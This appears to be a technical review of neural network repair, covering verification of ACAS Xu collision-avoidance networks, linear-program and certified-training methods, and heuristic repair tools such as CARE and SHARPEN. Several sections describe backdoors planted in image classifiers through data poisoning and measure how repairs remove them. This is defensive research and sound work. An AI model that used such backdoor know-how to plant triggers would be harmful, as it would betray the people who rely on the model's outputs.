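# Repairing neural networks after verification failures: robustness, safety rules and formal guarantees

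## What verification finds and what a repair must do

Neural network repair means changing a trained neural network so that it meets a requirement it violated. It depends on neural network verification, which uses proof to determine whether a network behaves as required on every input in some set. Testing cannot determine this, even on millions of sample inputs, because most networks take continuous quantities such as speeds or brightnesses, and a fault can lie between any two samples. A verifier either rules the fault out or produces an input that triggers it. It does not change the network, so in practice a developer modifies the network, runs the verifier again, and repeats both steps until no violation remains. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021) call this loop tedious in *SpecRepair*. Repair methods aim to automate it or make it unnecessary.

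### Networks and specifications

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. One widely used function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A unit is on if its sum is positive and off otherwise. Once training has set the weights, the network is a fixed function N from a list of input numbers to a list of output numbers. In a classifier, each output is the score of one label.

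A network small enough to work through by hand, cut down from an example by Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, has one input x, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

y = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

When x is between 0 and 1, only the first unit is on, and y = −x. When x is above 1, both units are on, and y = −x + (x − 1) = −1. The graph slopes down from 0 to −1, bends at x = 1, and then stays flat. An input's activation pattern is the record of which units are on. The network is a linear function of its input wherever the pattern stays the same, and it bends only where a unit switches on or off. Larger ReLU networks have the same structure with far more pieces. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, although most never occur.

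A specification is a set of properties. Each property pairs a set X of inputs with a set Y of acceptable outputs, and the network satisfies it when

for all x in X, N(x) is in Y.

An input in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample. For the small network, let X be the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 and Y the interval from −0.8 to −0.4. The network violates this property because its output at x = 1 is −1, so x = 1 is a counterexample.

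Robustness is a special case in which X is a small box of inputs around an example with a known label, with each coordinate within ε of the example's, and Y is the set of outputs that give that label the best score. The property holds if no disturbance within the box changes the label. Writing such a property requires only a labelled example and a value for ε. A safety property comes from knowledge of the task, and its region need not surround any particular example. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues justified their new method by claiming that existing repair procedures mainly considered robustness.

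### ACAS Xu

The usual test bed for safety properties is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the system's developers first used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, whose size was a concern for certified avionics hardware, and then explored replacing it with neural networks. The prototype's 45 networks together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to one's own, one's own speed, and the intruder's speed. The previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine, determine which network applies.

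The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The advised action is the one with the lowest score, whereas most image classifiers pick the class with the highest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, and papers on repair often use properties 2 and 8. The table lists these two along with a robustness property that Bauer-Marquart and colleagues used for MNIST, a dataset of greyscale images of handwritten digits.

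| | Property 2 | Property 8 | Robustness of one MNIST digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | the 36 whose previous advisory was a turn | one: previous advisory weak left, 100 seconds to loss of vertical separation | one digit classifier |
| Inputs | 5 | 5 | 784 (28 × 28 pixels) |
| Region X | distance at least 55,947.691 feet, own speed at least 1,145 feet per second, intruder's speed at most 60, both angles free | distance up to 60,760 feet, intruder behind and to the right, headings within 0.1 radians of each other, both speeds from 600 to 1,200 feet per second | every pixel within 0.03 of its value in the example |
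| Acceptable outputs Y | clear of conflict does not have the highest score | clear of conflict or weak left has the lowest score | the correct digit has the highest score |

Property 2 requires that the network never rank "clear of conflict" as the worst of the five options when the intruder is far away and much slower. This is a weak requirement, because the network does not have to advise "clear of conflict" to meet it. Property 8 requires the network to either continue or end a weak left turn that is already under way when there is plenty of vertical separation.

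The ACAS Xu regions have few dimensions and wide ranges. Property 2 covers an intruder in any direction on any heading, and property 8 covers every distance the system handles. The MNIST box has 784 dimensions and is very thin in each. A method can work on one shape and fail on the other, so a count of successful repairs means little without knowing which kind of region was involved. The sets of acceptable outputs differ too. The robustness property requires the correct digit to score higher than every other digit, so several comparisons must all hold. Properties 2 and 8 require only one of several conditions to hold, which is harder for the linear methods described below to handle.

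A specification can also be wrong, or stricter than its designers need. Katz and colleagues found that 35 of the 36 networks violated property 2, but later judged this acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even for a distant intruder. The counterexample to property 8, however, was a real fault, and confirmed a departure from the lookup table that had already appeared in simulation. Yet 33 of the 36 ACAS Xu problems on which Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested repair concern property 2. Property 2 is still a suitable benchmark because it is precise and the networks violate it, but success on ACAS Xu mostly measures the ability to impose a written rule, and much less the ability to remove known dangers.

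### How a verifier answers

A verifier searches X for a counterexample. It either finds one, proves that none exists, or returns "unknown" because it ran out of time or its calculation was too coarse. A verifier is sound if its proofs and counterexamples are always correct, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time.

Katz and colleagues proved that their procedure, Reluplex, is sound and complete. They also proved that the underlying problem is NP-complete, so every known complete method can take exponential time in the worst case. The problem is hard because units can switch on or off. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the problem becomes a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints and can be solved in polynomial time. To look for a counterexample, it is enough to check whether the constraints have any solution. With 300 units,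 there are too many on/off patterns to try them all, so Reluplex temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, adjusts them step by step, and splits into an "on" case and an "off" case only when the adjustments keep failing. Property 8 still took 116,697 splits and about eleven hours. Reluplex ran out of time on property 7, which covers the entire input range of one network.

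Bound propagation takes less computation. It works layer by layer to compute bounds on the outputs that hold throughout the region. Suppose the task is to prove that the small network's output stays above −1.2 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. This is true, since the output never falls below −1. The crudest version replaces each quantity by an interval. The first unit lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The second unit's sum, x − 1, lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. The final output therefore lies between −1.5 and 0. Since −1.5 is below −1.2, the calculation doesn't prove the claim, and the answer is "unknown". The bound is loose because the interval method treats the two units as independent, although both receive the same x.

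A finer version keeps x in the formulas. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis and Property Refinement*, give the standard rule. If a unit's sum z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, two straight lines enclose the ReLU:

kz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any k from 0 to 1.

With k = 1, the rule gives ReLU(x − 1) ≥ x − 1, so y ≥ −x + x − 1 = −1, which proves the property. With k = 0, it gives only y ≥ −x, which reaches −1.5 again. Good verifiers therefore optimise the choice of line. They can also split the region, here at x = 1. The second unit is off from 0.5 to 1 and on from 1 to 1.5, so the network is linear on each half and the bounds are exact. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete. Repeated splitting, known as branch and bound, can make it complete, but the number of pieces may grow exponentially.

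The leading tools now work this way and have improved greatly since Reluplex. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three of the thirteen competing tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, including property 7, within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for 47. Larger image networks remain harder. The best tool settled 160 of 200 robustness problems for two networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, and 38 of 60 problems that the organisers had picked to include very hard ones.

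Of the two definite answers, a counterexample deserves more trust than a "proved" because anyone can check it by running the network on it. A "proved" usually comes without a proof that another program could check, and Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. The scoring reflects this concern by giving 10 points for a correct answer, none for an "unknown" and minus 150 for a wrong answer. Even so, the tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Rounding is another problem because the proofs assume exact arithmetic, which computers do not use. Katz and colleagues say that their own floating-point program does not guarantee the soundness they proved for the procedure. When a repair method relies on a verifier for its guarantee, any error in the verifier carries over to the repair.

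### From a counterexample to a repair

Point repair, the simplest kind, concerns a finite list of inputs, each with a required output. Region repair concerns a set of infinitely many inputs, such as the boxes in the table. A developer can check a point repair by running the network on every input in the list, but can't check a region repair this way. The difference between provable and heuristic repair therefore matters for regions. Provable repair returns a network only with a proof that it meets the specification, while heuristic repair relies on tests with sample inputs.

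The small network shows how a repair can become a linear program. Suppose tests have revealed the output −1 at x = 1 and at x = 1.5, where the requirement is a value from −0.8 to −0.4. Leave the hidden units alone and change only the two output weights, from −1 to −1 + p and from 1 to 1 + q. At x = 1 the hidden units have the values 1 and 0, and at x = 1.5 they have the values 1.5 and 0.5. The new outputs are therefore

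−1 + p at x = 1, and −1 + 1.5p + 0.5q at x = 1.5.

Both expressions are linear in p and q, so a linear program can find the smallest change, measured by |p| + |q|, that brings both outputs into the range. The solution is p = 0.2 and q = 0, which gives the outputs −0.8 and −0.7.

This works because the output weights come after the last ReLU. Doubling the weight on x inside the second unit, to ReLU(2x − 1), would change the slope of the graph and also move the bend from x = 1 to x = 0.5. The output at a given point is then no longer a linear function of the weight, which is why searching over a network's inner weights is hard. Linear programs are also limited because all their constraints must hold together. This suits a robustness property, but properties 2 and 8 can each be satisfied in more than one way, so a method based on linear programming has to choose one alternative in advance or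 solve a separate program for each.

Repairing individual points does not guarantee correct behavior across a region, as the same example shows. The change p = 0.3, q = 0 is slightly larger than necessary but also repairs both points, with outputs of −0.7 and −0.55. At x = 0.5, however, the output moves from −0.5, which was acceptable, to −0.35, which is not. If the real requirement covers the whole interval from 0.5 to 1.5, this repair has created a new counterexample.

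### Four demands, and why more training does not secure them

Sotoudeh and Thakur set four requirements for a repair. The new network must give correct outputs on the set of inputs that need repair. It should also do better on similar inputs outside that set (generalisation). It should behave as before on dissimilar inputs, where any loss of accuracy is called drawdown. The procedure must also finish in reasonable time.

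Generalisation matters most when the listed inputs represent a wider class. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe a digit classifier that is 96.5% accurate on clean images and 20% accurate on images with added fog. A developer who repairs it on a sample of foggy digits wants it to classify other foggy digits correctly too. Drawdown matters in every case, because a network that always gave the same safe answer would satisfy many specifications but be useless.

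Generalisation and drawdown are sometimes hard to tell apart. After the repair with p = 0.2, the small network's output at x = 2 rises from −1 to −0.6. This is generalisation if the requirement for x = 1 and x = 1.5 was meant to hold for larger x too, but drawdown if −1 was the right answer at x = 2. The specification does not cover x = 2, so only someone who knows the task can say which it is.

Measuring drawdown normally requires labelled test inputs, but none are openly available for ACAS Xu. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues therefore drew inputs uniformly from the input range and measured how often the repaired network gave the same advisory as the original and how much the scores changed. Agreement with the original network is a reasonable substitute, but a uniform sample gives rare encounters the same weight as common ones, and the original network's mistakes count as correct.

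Further training does not guarantee that a network will meet its specification. A developer can retrain the network on the original data with the counterexamples added, or fine-tune it by continuing the training on only a small set of new examples. Both methods use gradient descent, which moves the weights in small steps to lower the average error on the training examples. However long the training runs, the network can have a low average error on these finitely many examples and still violate the specification elsewhere in the region. It may even remain wrong on some of the training examples. Nor does a failure of gradient descent show that no repair exists, because another learning rate might have found one.

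Fine-tuning lowers the error on the new examples without constraining it on the old ones, so networks tend to lose what they had learned before. Retraining on the full original data offers some protection, but only on average, and Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that it can introduce new faults. Often the original data no longer exist, sometimes because privacy rules required their deletion. Neither procedure constrains the network's behaviour on inputs outside the training set, so the repair may or may not generalise.

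Retraining can also be slow. Sotoudeh and Thakur give the example of SqueezeNet, an image classifier that takes days or weeks to train, although its 727,626 parameters made it small even by the standards of 2021. Developers can't know beforehand how many combinations of settings they will have to try. Katz and colleagues intended to retrain the network that had violated property 8. Retraining could not ensure that the new network would meet property 8, or that it would still meet the properties the old one had met, so they would have had to verify it again.

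## Why most repair work aimed at robustness

### The claim and its four exceptions

In 2021, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues introduced SpecRepair, a tool that retrains a network on its counterexamples until a verifier can prove it correct. In the same paper, they wrote that earlier repair procedures mainly considered robustness and gave no safety guarantee. They found only four methods concerned with safety specifications. They judged three of these limited in scale: minimal modification, which searches for the smallest weight change that removes a fault; nRepair, which adds units that correct the network's behaviour as it runs; and PRDNN, which turns repair into a linear program. The fourth, DL2, adds logical rules to the training objective but does not guarantee that the trained network obeys them.

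The claim covers both what repair aims at and what it proves, and a method can fit one part without the other. DL2 aims at safety but proves nothing. Neither does CARE, a method from *Causality-based Neural Network Repair* (2022) that also aims at safety and adjusts the neurons most responsible for a fault. Under its definition, a network is safe if every safety property holds or if the rate of violations stays below a threshold. PatchPro, the method of *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), repairs robustness instead and proves the result.

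A low violation rate is much weaker than a proof. If a developer tests 10,000 random inputs from the region a safety property covers and finds no violations, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that violations fill less than about 0.03% of the region (3 divided by 10,000). In a collision-avoidance system, any such violations may occur in situations where aircraft meet.

### A count of sixteen methods

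The table below tests the claim on sixteen methods from 2019 to 2026. It builds on a 2025 comparison by Ma and colleagues of their own method, ProRepair, with six heuristic methods (NNrepair, Arachne, CARE, I-REPAIR, VeRe and AI-Lancet) and three provable ones (PRDNN, REASSURE and APRNN). That comparison covers proof and region repair but has no column for targets. The targets for several methods come from the papers that introduced them, such as *NNrepair* (2021), and others come from *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025). The table leaves out VeRe and AI-Lancet because neither comparison makes their targets clear.

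Besides ProRepair and the seven remaining predecessors, the other eight methods are SpecRepair, the three exceptions that Ma and colleagues did not compare, PatchPro, and three methods from 2026. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SHARPEN, which locates suspect neurons and searches for better weights without gradients. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma and Xuan, 2026) presents PROF, which makes a network treat similar individuals alike. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) comes from control engineering and deals with networks that steer a physical system, such as a docking spacecraft.

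| Method | Target | Inputs covered | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 (2019) | safety rules | regions | no |
| Minimal modification (2020) | safety rules | points | yes |
| nRepair (2020) | safety rules | regions | yes |
| NNrepair (2021) | accuracy, data poisoning, robustness | points | no |
| PRDNN (2021) | wrong predictions, safety rules | both | yes |
| SpecRepair (2021) | safety rules, robustness | regions | yes |
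| CARE (2022) | fairness, backdoors, safety rules | points | no |
| I-REPAIR (2022) | wrong predictions | points | no |
| REASSURE (2022) | wrong predictions, safety rules | both | yes |
| Arachne (2023) | wrong predictions | points | no |
| APRNN (2023) | wrong predictions, safety rules | both | yes |
| PatchPro (2024) | robustness | regions | yes |
| ProRepair (2025) | robustness, corrupted images, backdoors, safety rules | both | yes |
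| SHARPEN (2026) | backdoors, robustness, fairness | points | no |
| PROF (2026) | fairness | regions | yes |
| *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* | safety rules | regions | yes |

A backdoor is a hidden trigger, planted during training, that makes the network give an answer the attacker chose. Attackers can plant one through data poisoning, which means tampering with the training data.

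Ten of the sixteen methods address safety rules and only five address robustness, partly because the list deliberately includes SpecRepair and its four exceptions. Of the remaining eleven, six correct wrong predictions (counting accuracy and corrupted images), five address safety rules and four address robustness, with some methods counted more than once. The five that address safety rules all appeared after 2021, and two of them, REASSURE and APRNN, are general procedures that also accept other kinds of property. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues were therefore right that safety was a rare target when they wrote, but the other methods targeted wrong predictions at least as often as robustness.

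A larger collection supports the same conclusion. You et al. searched software engineering and AI venues and found 36 methods for fixing wrong predictions, including nRepair, PRDNN and SpecRepair. They excluded work on fairness and backdoors, so their list cannot be used to work out each target's share of the field. They treat robustness, fairness and backward compatibility (whether the new network still gets right what the old one got right) as properties that a fix might damage. In this literature, then, a repair is often meant to correct predictions while preserving robustness.

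Whether most repair work aimed at robustness depends largely on how broadly the word is used. You et al. count resistance to fog and rain as robustness, along with resistance to an attacker's deliberate changes. On that definition, PRDNN's repair of foggy digits is robustness repair too. The claim holds best in a broad form: most repair methods took their requirements from labelled examples and disturbed copies of them, and few took them from rules written for the task.

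The statement about proof needs a correction of its own. Three of the four exceptions did give guarantees in 2021, only at small scale. In the table, eight of the ten methods that address safety rules come with a proof, against two of the other six. A likely reason, though an inference, is that safety rules usually cover regions, where tests alone settle little. SHARPEN shows what success means without a proof. For a backdoor, Sun and colleagues measure

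attack success rate = (test inputs that the network assigns to the attacker's class) / (all test inputs in the attack set).

A repair succeeds if this rate falls to or below a chosen threshold and accuracy on clean data drops by no more than a chosen amount. Both quantities are measured only on the test inputs, so they don't show how the network behaves on any other input.

### Why requirements came from labelled examples

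The best-documented reason is that nobody knows how to write most of the rules a network should follow. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) attributes the emphasis on robustness in verification to the high-dimensional inputs of modern networks, such as images and text. It argues that for these inputs, a specification of what the network should do is often impractical or impossible to write, while robustness remains well defined. A rule for a pedestrian detector, for example, would have to describe every array of pixels that shows a pedestrian, and such a description would make the network largely unnecessary. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, calls finding suitable properties one of the field's hardest and least discussed problems.

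These sources discuss verification, but it is reasonable to infer that repair work inherited the same focus on robustness, because a repair method needs a property that someone can already state and check. For example, *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) aims to help developers maintain safety properties, but demonstrates its method by repairing the adversarial robustness of small networks.

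Robustness properties are also easy to produce in bulk. Ladner and colleagues describe a CIFAR-100 benchmark in the 2026 verification competition whose organisers obtained 200 specifications from 200 randomly chosen test images. The ten ACAS Xu rules yield 186 problems only because the organisers apply four of them to all 45 networks. A benchmark from Collins Aerospace, whose networks estimate the remaining life of aircraft components, includes both kinds of property. A script with a random seed generates as many robustness properties around test data as the user wants, while the "if-then" properties, which set a range of acceptable estimates for given ranges of sensor readings, come as a small fixed set.

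Public image datasets, unlike ACAS Xu, come with labelled test inputs that researchers can use to measure drawdown. This convenience probably drew repair research towards image classifiers, although none of the works discussed here gives it as a motive. Written rules have since become less scarce. The 2026 competition includes limits on power flow in electricity grids and stability conditions for a model of a quadrotor drone, though these benchmarks test verifiers, not repair methods.

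File formats reinforced the preference for robustness. VNN-LIB, the standard language for specifying properties to a verifier, was built around robustness, and Alberti and colleagues point out that it could not express a property relating two networks, or two runs of one network. Designers of other benchmarks had to work around the format's limits. For example, the electricity-grid benchmark attaches the physical equations to the network as extra layers because the format lacks sines and cosines. Version 2.0 removes some of these limits, and four of the competition's benchmarks, with 200 of its 3,618 problems, exist only in that version.

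Even a written rule sometimes becomes a set of boxes around examples. European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when asked, and a benchmark called safeNLP turns part of that duty into a verification problem. It contains questions asking whether a chatbot is human, with many rewordings of each, and a language model converts every version into a list of numbers. The smallest box that contains all versions of a question becomes the input region, and a small classifier must recognise every point in it as such a question. The specification therefore has the same form as robustness, although the rule comes from law. A new wording of the question may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

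Small regions are also easier to verify because they contain fewer of the bends that force a verifier to approximate or split the problem into cases. The two-unit network from the previous section, y = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), has no bend between x = 0.4 and x = 0.6, so evaluating it at those two points gives its exact bounds on that interval. Large regions have been an even bigger problem for provable repair than for verification. According to Ma and colleagues, the earlier provable methods keep every unit's on/off state fixed across the region they repair, which becomes harder as the region grows or gains dimensions.

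*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) reports that verification almost exclusively considers small regions around known inputs. Repair researchers did the same, perhaps because it made proofs easier, but this too is an inference, as no source gives that reason. The explanation was more convincing in 2021 than it is now, because the leading verifiers now settle every ACAS Xu problem within two minutes.

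The drawback of robustness properties is that they cover little of the input space. For the MNIST property in the previous section, each of 784 pixels may vary within an interval at most 0.06 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. The box therefore fills at most 0.06⁷⁸⁴ of the input space, or about 10⁻⁹⁵⁸. This figure overstates the problem because almost all of that space is meaningless noise, but real images also fall outside the boxes. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) shows that a test image can lie much further from its nearest training image than any distance over which a verifier can prove robustness, so proofs around the training images do not cover it. The paper also notes that the reference data can be faulty, in which case a proof of robustness guarantees that the network repeats the error on nearby inputs.

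Researchers have proposed broader specifications that still don't need an expert to write them. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* uses activation patterns, so the requirement covers all inputs that switch certain units on and off in the way typical of a class. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for the smallest such pattern that suffices, since a pattern that fixes fewer units covers more inputs. The hyperproperties work instead requires the network to classify every pair of nearby inputs alike, with no reference example. Both approaches cover many more inputs than a small box does. But an activation pattern comes from the network being checked, and a network can classify two nearby inputs alike and still be wrong about both, so neither approach replaces a rule such as property 8.

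### Adversarial training

The table omits adversarial training, the most common remedy for poor robustness, which trains a network on deliberately disturbed examples. *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025) lists it among conventional repair techniques, but You and colleagues exclude new training algorithms from their definition of model fixing. The claim that repair work mainly addressed robustness is much easier to accept if adversarial training counts as repair whenever a developer applies it to an existing network.

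Its goal is to choose the weights w that minimise the average, over the training examples, of

max over x′ in the box around x of loss(N_w(x′), label of x).

The maximum is the worst loss that any permitted disturbance can cause. Computing it exactly is as hard as verification, so developers estimate it with an attack, usually projected gradient descent. The attack starts somewhere in the box, calculates which small change to the input would raise the loss fastest, takes a step in that direction, and moves back to the edge if it leaves the box. After several such steps the attack stops, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at that point.

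That point gives a lower bound on the worst loss, because a worse point may exist elsewhere in the box. Bound propagation gives an upper bound:

loss at the attacked point ≤ worst loss in the box ≤ loss computed from propagated bounds.

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the perturbed inputs that an attack finds, but this loss can be small even when the worst-case loss is large. Proving that no allowed perturbation can change the label requires a small enough upper bound on the worst-case loss.

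The two-unit network shows how an attack can miss a fault. Suppose the requirement is y ≤ −0.6 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The network violates it at x = 0.5, where y = −0.5. An attack that tries to raise y from a start at x = 1.2 stays there because the graph is flat. From x = 0.9, it would have moved left and found the violation. Running the attack from many starting points makes a miss less likely, but failed attacks can't prove that the requirement holds, however many there are. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) warns that adversarially trained networks may remain vulnerable to stronger attacks. Even an exact maximum would cover only the boxes around the training examples.

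Certified training minimises an upper bound, or a mixture of the two bounds, so that a verifier can later prove robustness. *CTBENCH* (2024) compares the approaches on one network architecture. Of the certified methods below, TAPS propagates bounds through the first part of the network and uses an attack on the rest. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses. All figures are percentages of test images.

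| Images and permitted change per pixel | Training | Correct when undisturbed | Correct under attack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | adversarial | 99.47 | 98.97 | about 0 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | certified (TAPS) | 99.16 | 98.58 | 98.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial | 78.71 | 35.93 | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | certified (MTL-IBP) | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |

The entries of "about 0" mean that the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The adversarially trained networks may still be robust, and on MNIST the attack results suggest that they are. They are hard to verify partly because many of their units switch within a box. At the smaller MNIST disturbance, a network trained on propagated bounds had about a third as many such units as one trained with an advanced form of adversarial training.

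Obtaining the proof reduces ordinary accuracy by 0.31 percentage points on MNIST and by more than 24 points on CIFAR-10, where the number of images that withstand the attack barely changes. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) confirms that certified networks still offer a worse balance of robustness and accuracy than networks trained only against attacks. A developer who values average performance on photographs therefore has a good reason to accept robustness without proof. That reason is much weaker for a network that has five inputs and must follow a written rule about when an aircraft may turn.

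## CARE and related methods: adjusting suspect neurons without proof

CARE, the method of *Causality-based Neural Network Repair*, changes a few of a network's weights, tests the result on sample inputs, and keeps the change if fewer outputs are wrong. Even a small network has thousands of weights, so CARE first looks for the neurons most responsible for the fault, a step software engineers call fault localisation. It then searches for better weights for those neurons only.

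### How CARE picks and changes neurons

CARE tests the hidden neurons one at a time. It holds a neuron's output h at a fixed value β whatever the input, runs the network on many sampled inputs, and averages a measure y of the behaviour in question:

effect of the neuron = E[ y | do(h = β) ].

The notation do(h = β), from causal inference, means that the experimenter sets h to β rather than selecting inputs for which h happens to equal β. The measure y depends on the task. For a backdoor, y is the score of the attacker's class. For fairness, it is the difference between the scores of two people who differ only in a protected attribute such as gender. For a safety property, it is the score of a desirable output.

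In the two-unit network from the first section, for example, y = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), the output was too low for inputs from 0.5 to 1.5, where it averages −0.875. Holding the first unit at 0 raises the average to 0.125, while holding the second at 0 lowers it to −1. The first unit is therefore the suspect, and the linear program in that section also changed only the first unit's output weight. However, testing neurons one at a time can miss both of two neurons when either is enough to cause a fault, because holding only one of them at 0 makes little difference.

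CARE keeps the 10% of neurons with the largest effects. In a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, this left 13 neurons. Ranking the neurons took 12,400 samples and two minutes.

The search for new weights uses particle swarm optimisation, which needs no gradients. Each of 20 "particles" is a complete set of candidate weights for the chosen neurons. At every step, a particle at position x with velocity v moves as follows:

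v ← 0.8v + r₁(p − x) + r₂(g − x), then x ← x + v.

Here p is the best position this particle has found so far, g is the best that any particle has found, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 0.41. The particles therefore drift towards weights that have already scored well. The score, which should be as low as possible, is

(1 − α) × rate of unwanted behaviour + α × (1 − accuracy).

The developer chooses α, between 0 and 1, to set how much accuracy matters relative to the fix, and this choice can greatly affect the result. For example, one network trained on a bank's marketing data favoured some age groups over others by up to 5.4 percentage points. The search reduced this gap to 0.1 points with α = 0.1, but only to 3.7 points with α = 0.9. The search stops when the property holds on the samples, when ten steps in a row bring no improvement, or after 100 steps. CARE reports an error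 if accuracy has dropped by more than 3%.

### What counted as repaired

*Causality-based Neural Network Repair* tests CARE on three ACAS Xu networks, each of which violated one safety property. The test inputs for each network were 10,000 counterexamples and 10,000 inputs that the original network had handled correctly. The results are averages over five runs.

| Property | Old counterexamples that still violate it | Previously correct inputs that now violate it | Total time |
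|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 168 seconds |
| 7 | 0.01% | 0% | 325 seconds |
| 8 | 0.65% | 0% | 503 seconds |

The paper counts all three as successes because every violation rate fell below 1%. Under the definition of a specification used in verification, the network for property 8 still fails, because about 65 of the 10,000 test inputs are counterexamples. The network for property 7 also fails, on about one input. Only the network for property 2 might satisfy its property everywhere, and the test can't show whether it does. The third column is also a lenient measure of drawdown. It counts only violations, so it would miss a changed advisory that the property allows, and property 2 allows almost any advisory.

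The fairness experiment required the probability of a favourable prediction to differ by at most 1 percentage point between groups. CARE narrowed the gap in all six cases, by 61.9% on average, and the paper describes every network as repaired. In three cases, however, the remaining gaps were 1.2, 2.3 and 3.7 points, all above the limit.

CARE did better on backdoors. In a traffic-sign classifier, a small white square in the corner of an image produced the attacker's label 98% of the time before the repair and never on the test images afterwards. Accuracy fell only from 96.57% to 96.54%. The experimenters assumed that a defender would not know the trigger, so they reconstructed one from the network and used it to measure success. The reconstructed trigger does not look exactly like the original.

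The choice of neurons matters. For property 8, changing the neurons that CARE selected removed 99% of the violations. The same search removed 2% with randomly chosen neurons, 0.04% with neurons chosen by gradient, and 57% when it could change every weight but had no extra time. For fairness, localisation mainly protected behaviour that was already right. Changing random neurons reduced one network's racial gap by more than CARE did (99.5% against 72%), but it lowered accuracy by 14 points instead of 3.

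### Other ways to find the suspects

*Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019; journal version 2023) selects individual weights instead of whole neurons. It calculates two quantities for each weight. The first is the gradient of the error, which measures how strongly a small change in the weight would affect the mistake. The second is the weight's forward impact, which is its share of the signal entering the next neuron multiplied by that neuron's influence on the output. Arachne computes both on misclassified inputs and divides each by one plus its value on correctly classified inputs, so that weights important to correct behaviour rank lower. It keeps every weight that no other weight exceeds on both scores, usually fewer than 30.

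Arachne then uses differential evolution, which builds a new candidate by adding the scaled difference of two existing candidates to a third. The new candidate replaces an existing one if it scores at least as well. A correctly classified input scores 1 and a misclassified one scores 1/(1 + loss), so greater confidence in an already correct answer doesn't raise a candidate's score. By default, the originally misclassified inputs count ten times as much as the others.

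Sohn and colleagues evaluated most of these repairs on inputs that the search had not used. On average, a repair corrected 61.3% of unseen errors of the targeted kind, compared with 10.2% for Apricot, an earlier method that includes retraining. The repairs generalised well for such small changes, but left almost four in ten of those errors uncorrected.

In *Repairing misclassifications in neural networks using limited data*, Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio (2022) present I-REPAIR, which uses gradients to make localised weight changes that correct a finite list of misclassified inputs. The method needs no access to the training set, so it can be used when the original data no longer exist. They report accuracy losses up to 90% smaller than those of competing methods.

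Sun and colleagues' SHARPEN, published in April 2026, changes both halves of the procedure. It ranks neurons by Shapley values, which in game theory credit each player with their average contribution over all the teams they could join. Calculating these values exactly is intractable for a large network, so SHARPEN approximates them in one backward pass. To locate a backdoor, it compares each neuron's contribution in the attacked network with its contribution in a clean copy, first layer by layer and then within the most suspicious layers. The researchers had a clean copy because they had planted the backdoor themselves, but a developer who downloads a compromised network usually doesn't have one.

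SHARPEN replaces the particle swarm search with an evolution strategy called CMA-ES. CMA-ES draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and reshapes it after each round, so that weights that work best when changed together tend to change together. Each candidate's score combines the remaining violation, the loss of accuracy, the distance between the repaired network's internal activations and normal ones, and the size of the weight change.

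SHARPEN's advantage over CARE is largest on big networks. On VGG16, a widely used image classifier, CARE ran for about 11 hours and reduced the success of three backdoor attacks by less than 2%. SHARPEN took three minutes and reduced it by between 87% and 99.8%, though clean accuracy fell by 11.3% in the worst case. After SHARPEN's repair, the network still assigned about 13% of the images carrying one trigger, a faint watermark, to the attacker's class. Sun and colleagues did not test their method on ACAS Xu or any other written safety rule. It makes the search faster and better aimed, but it still checks the repair only on a sample of inputs.

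### DeepProv and robustness

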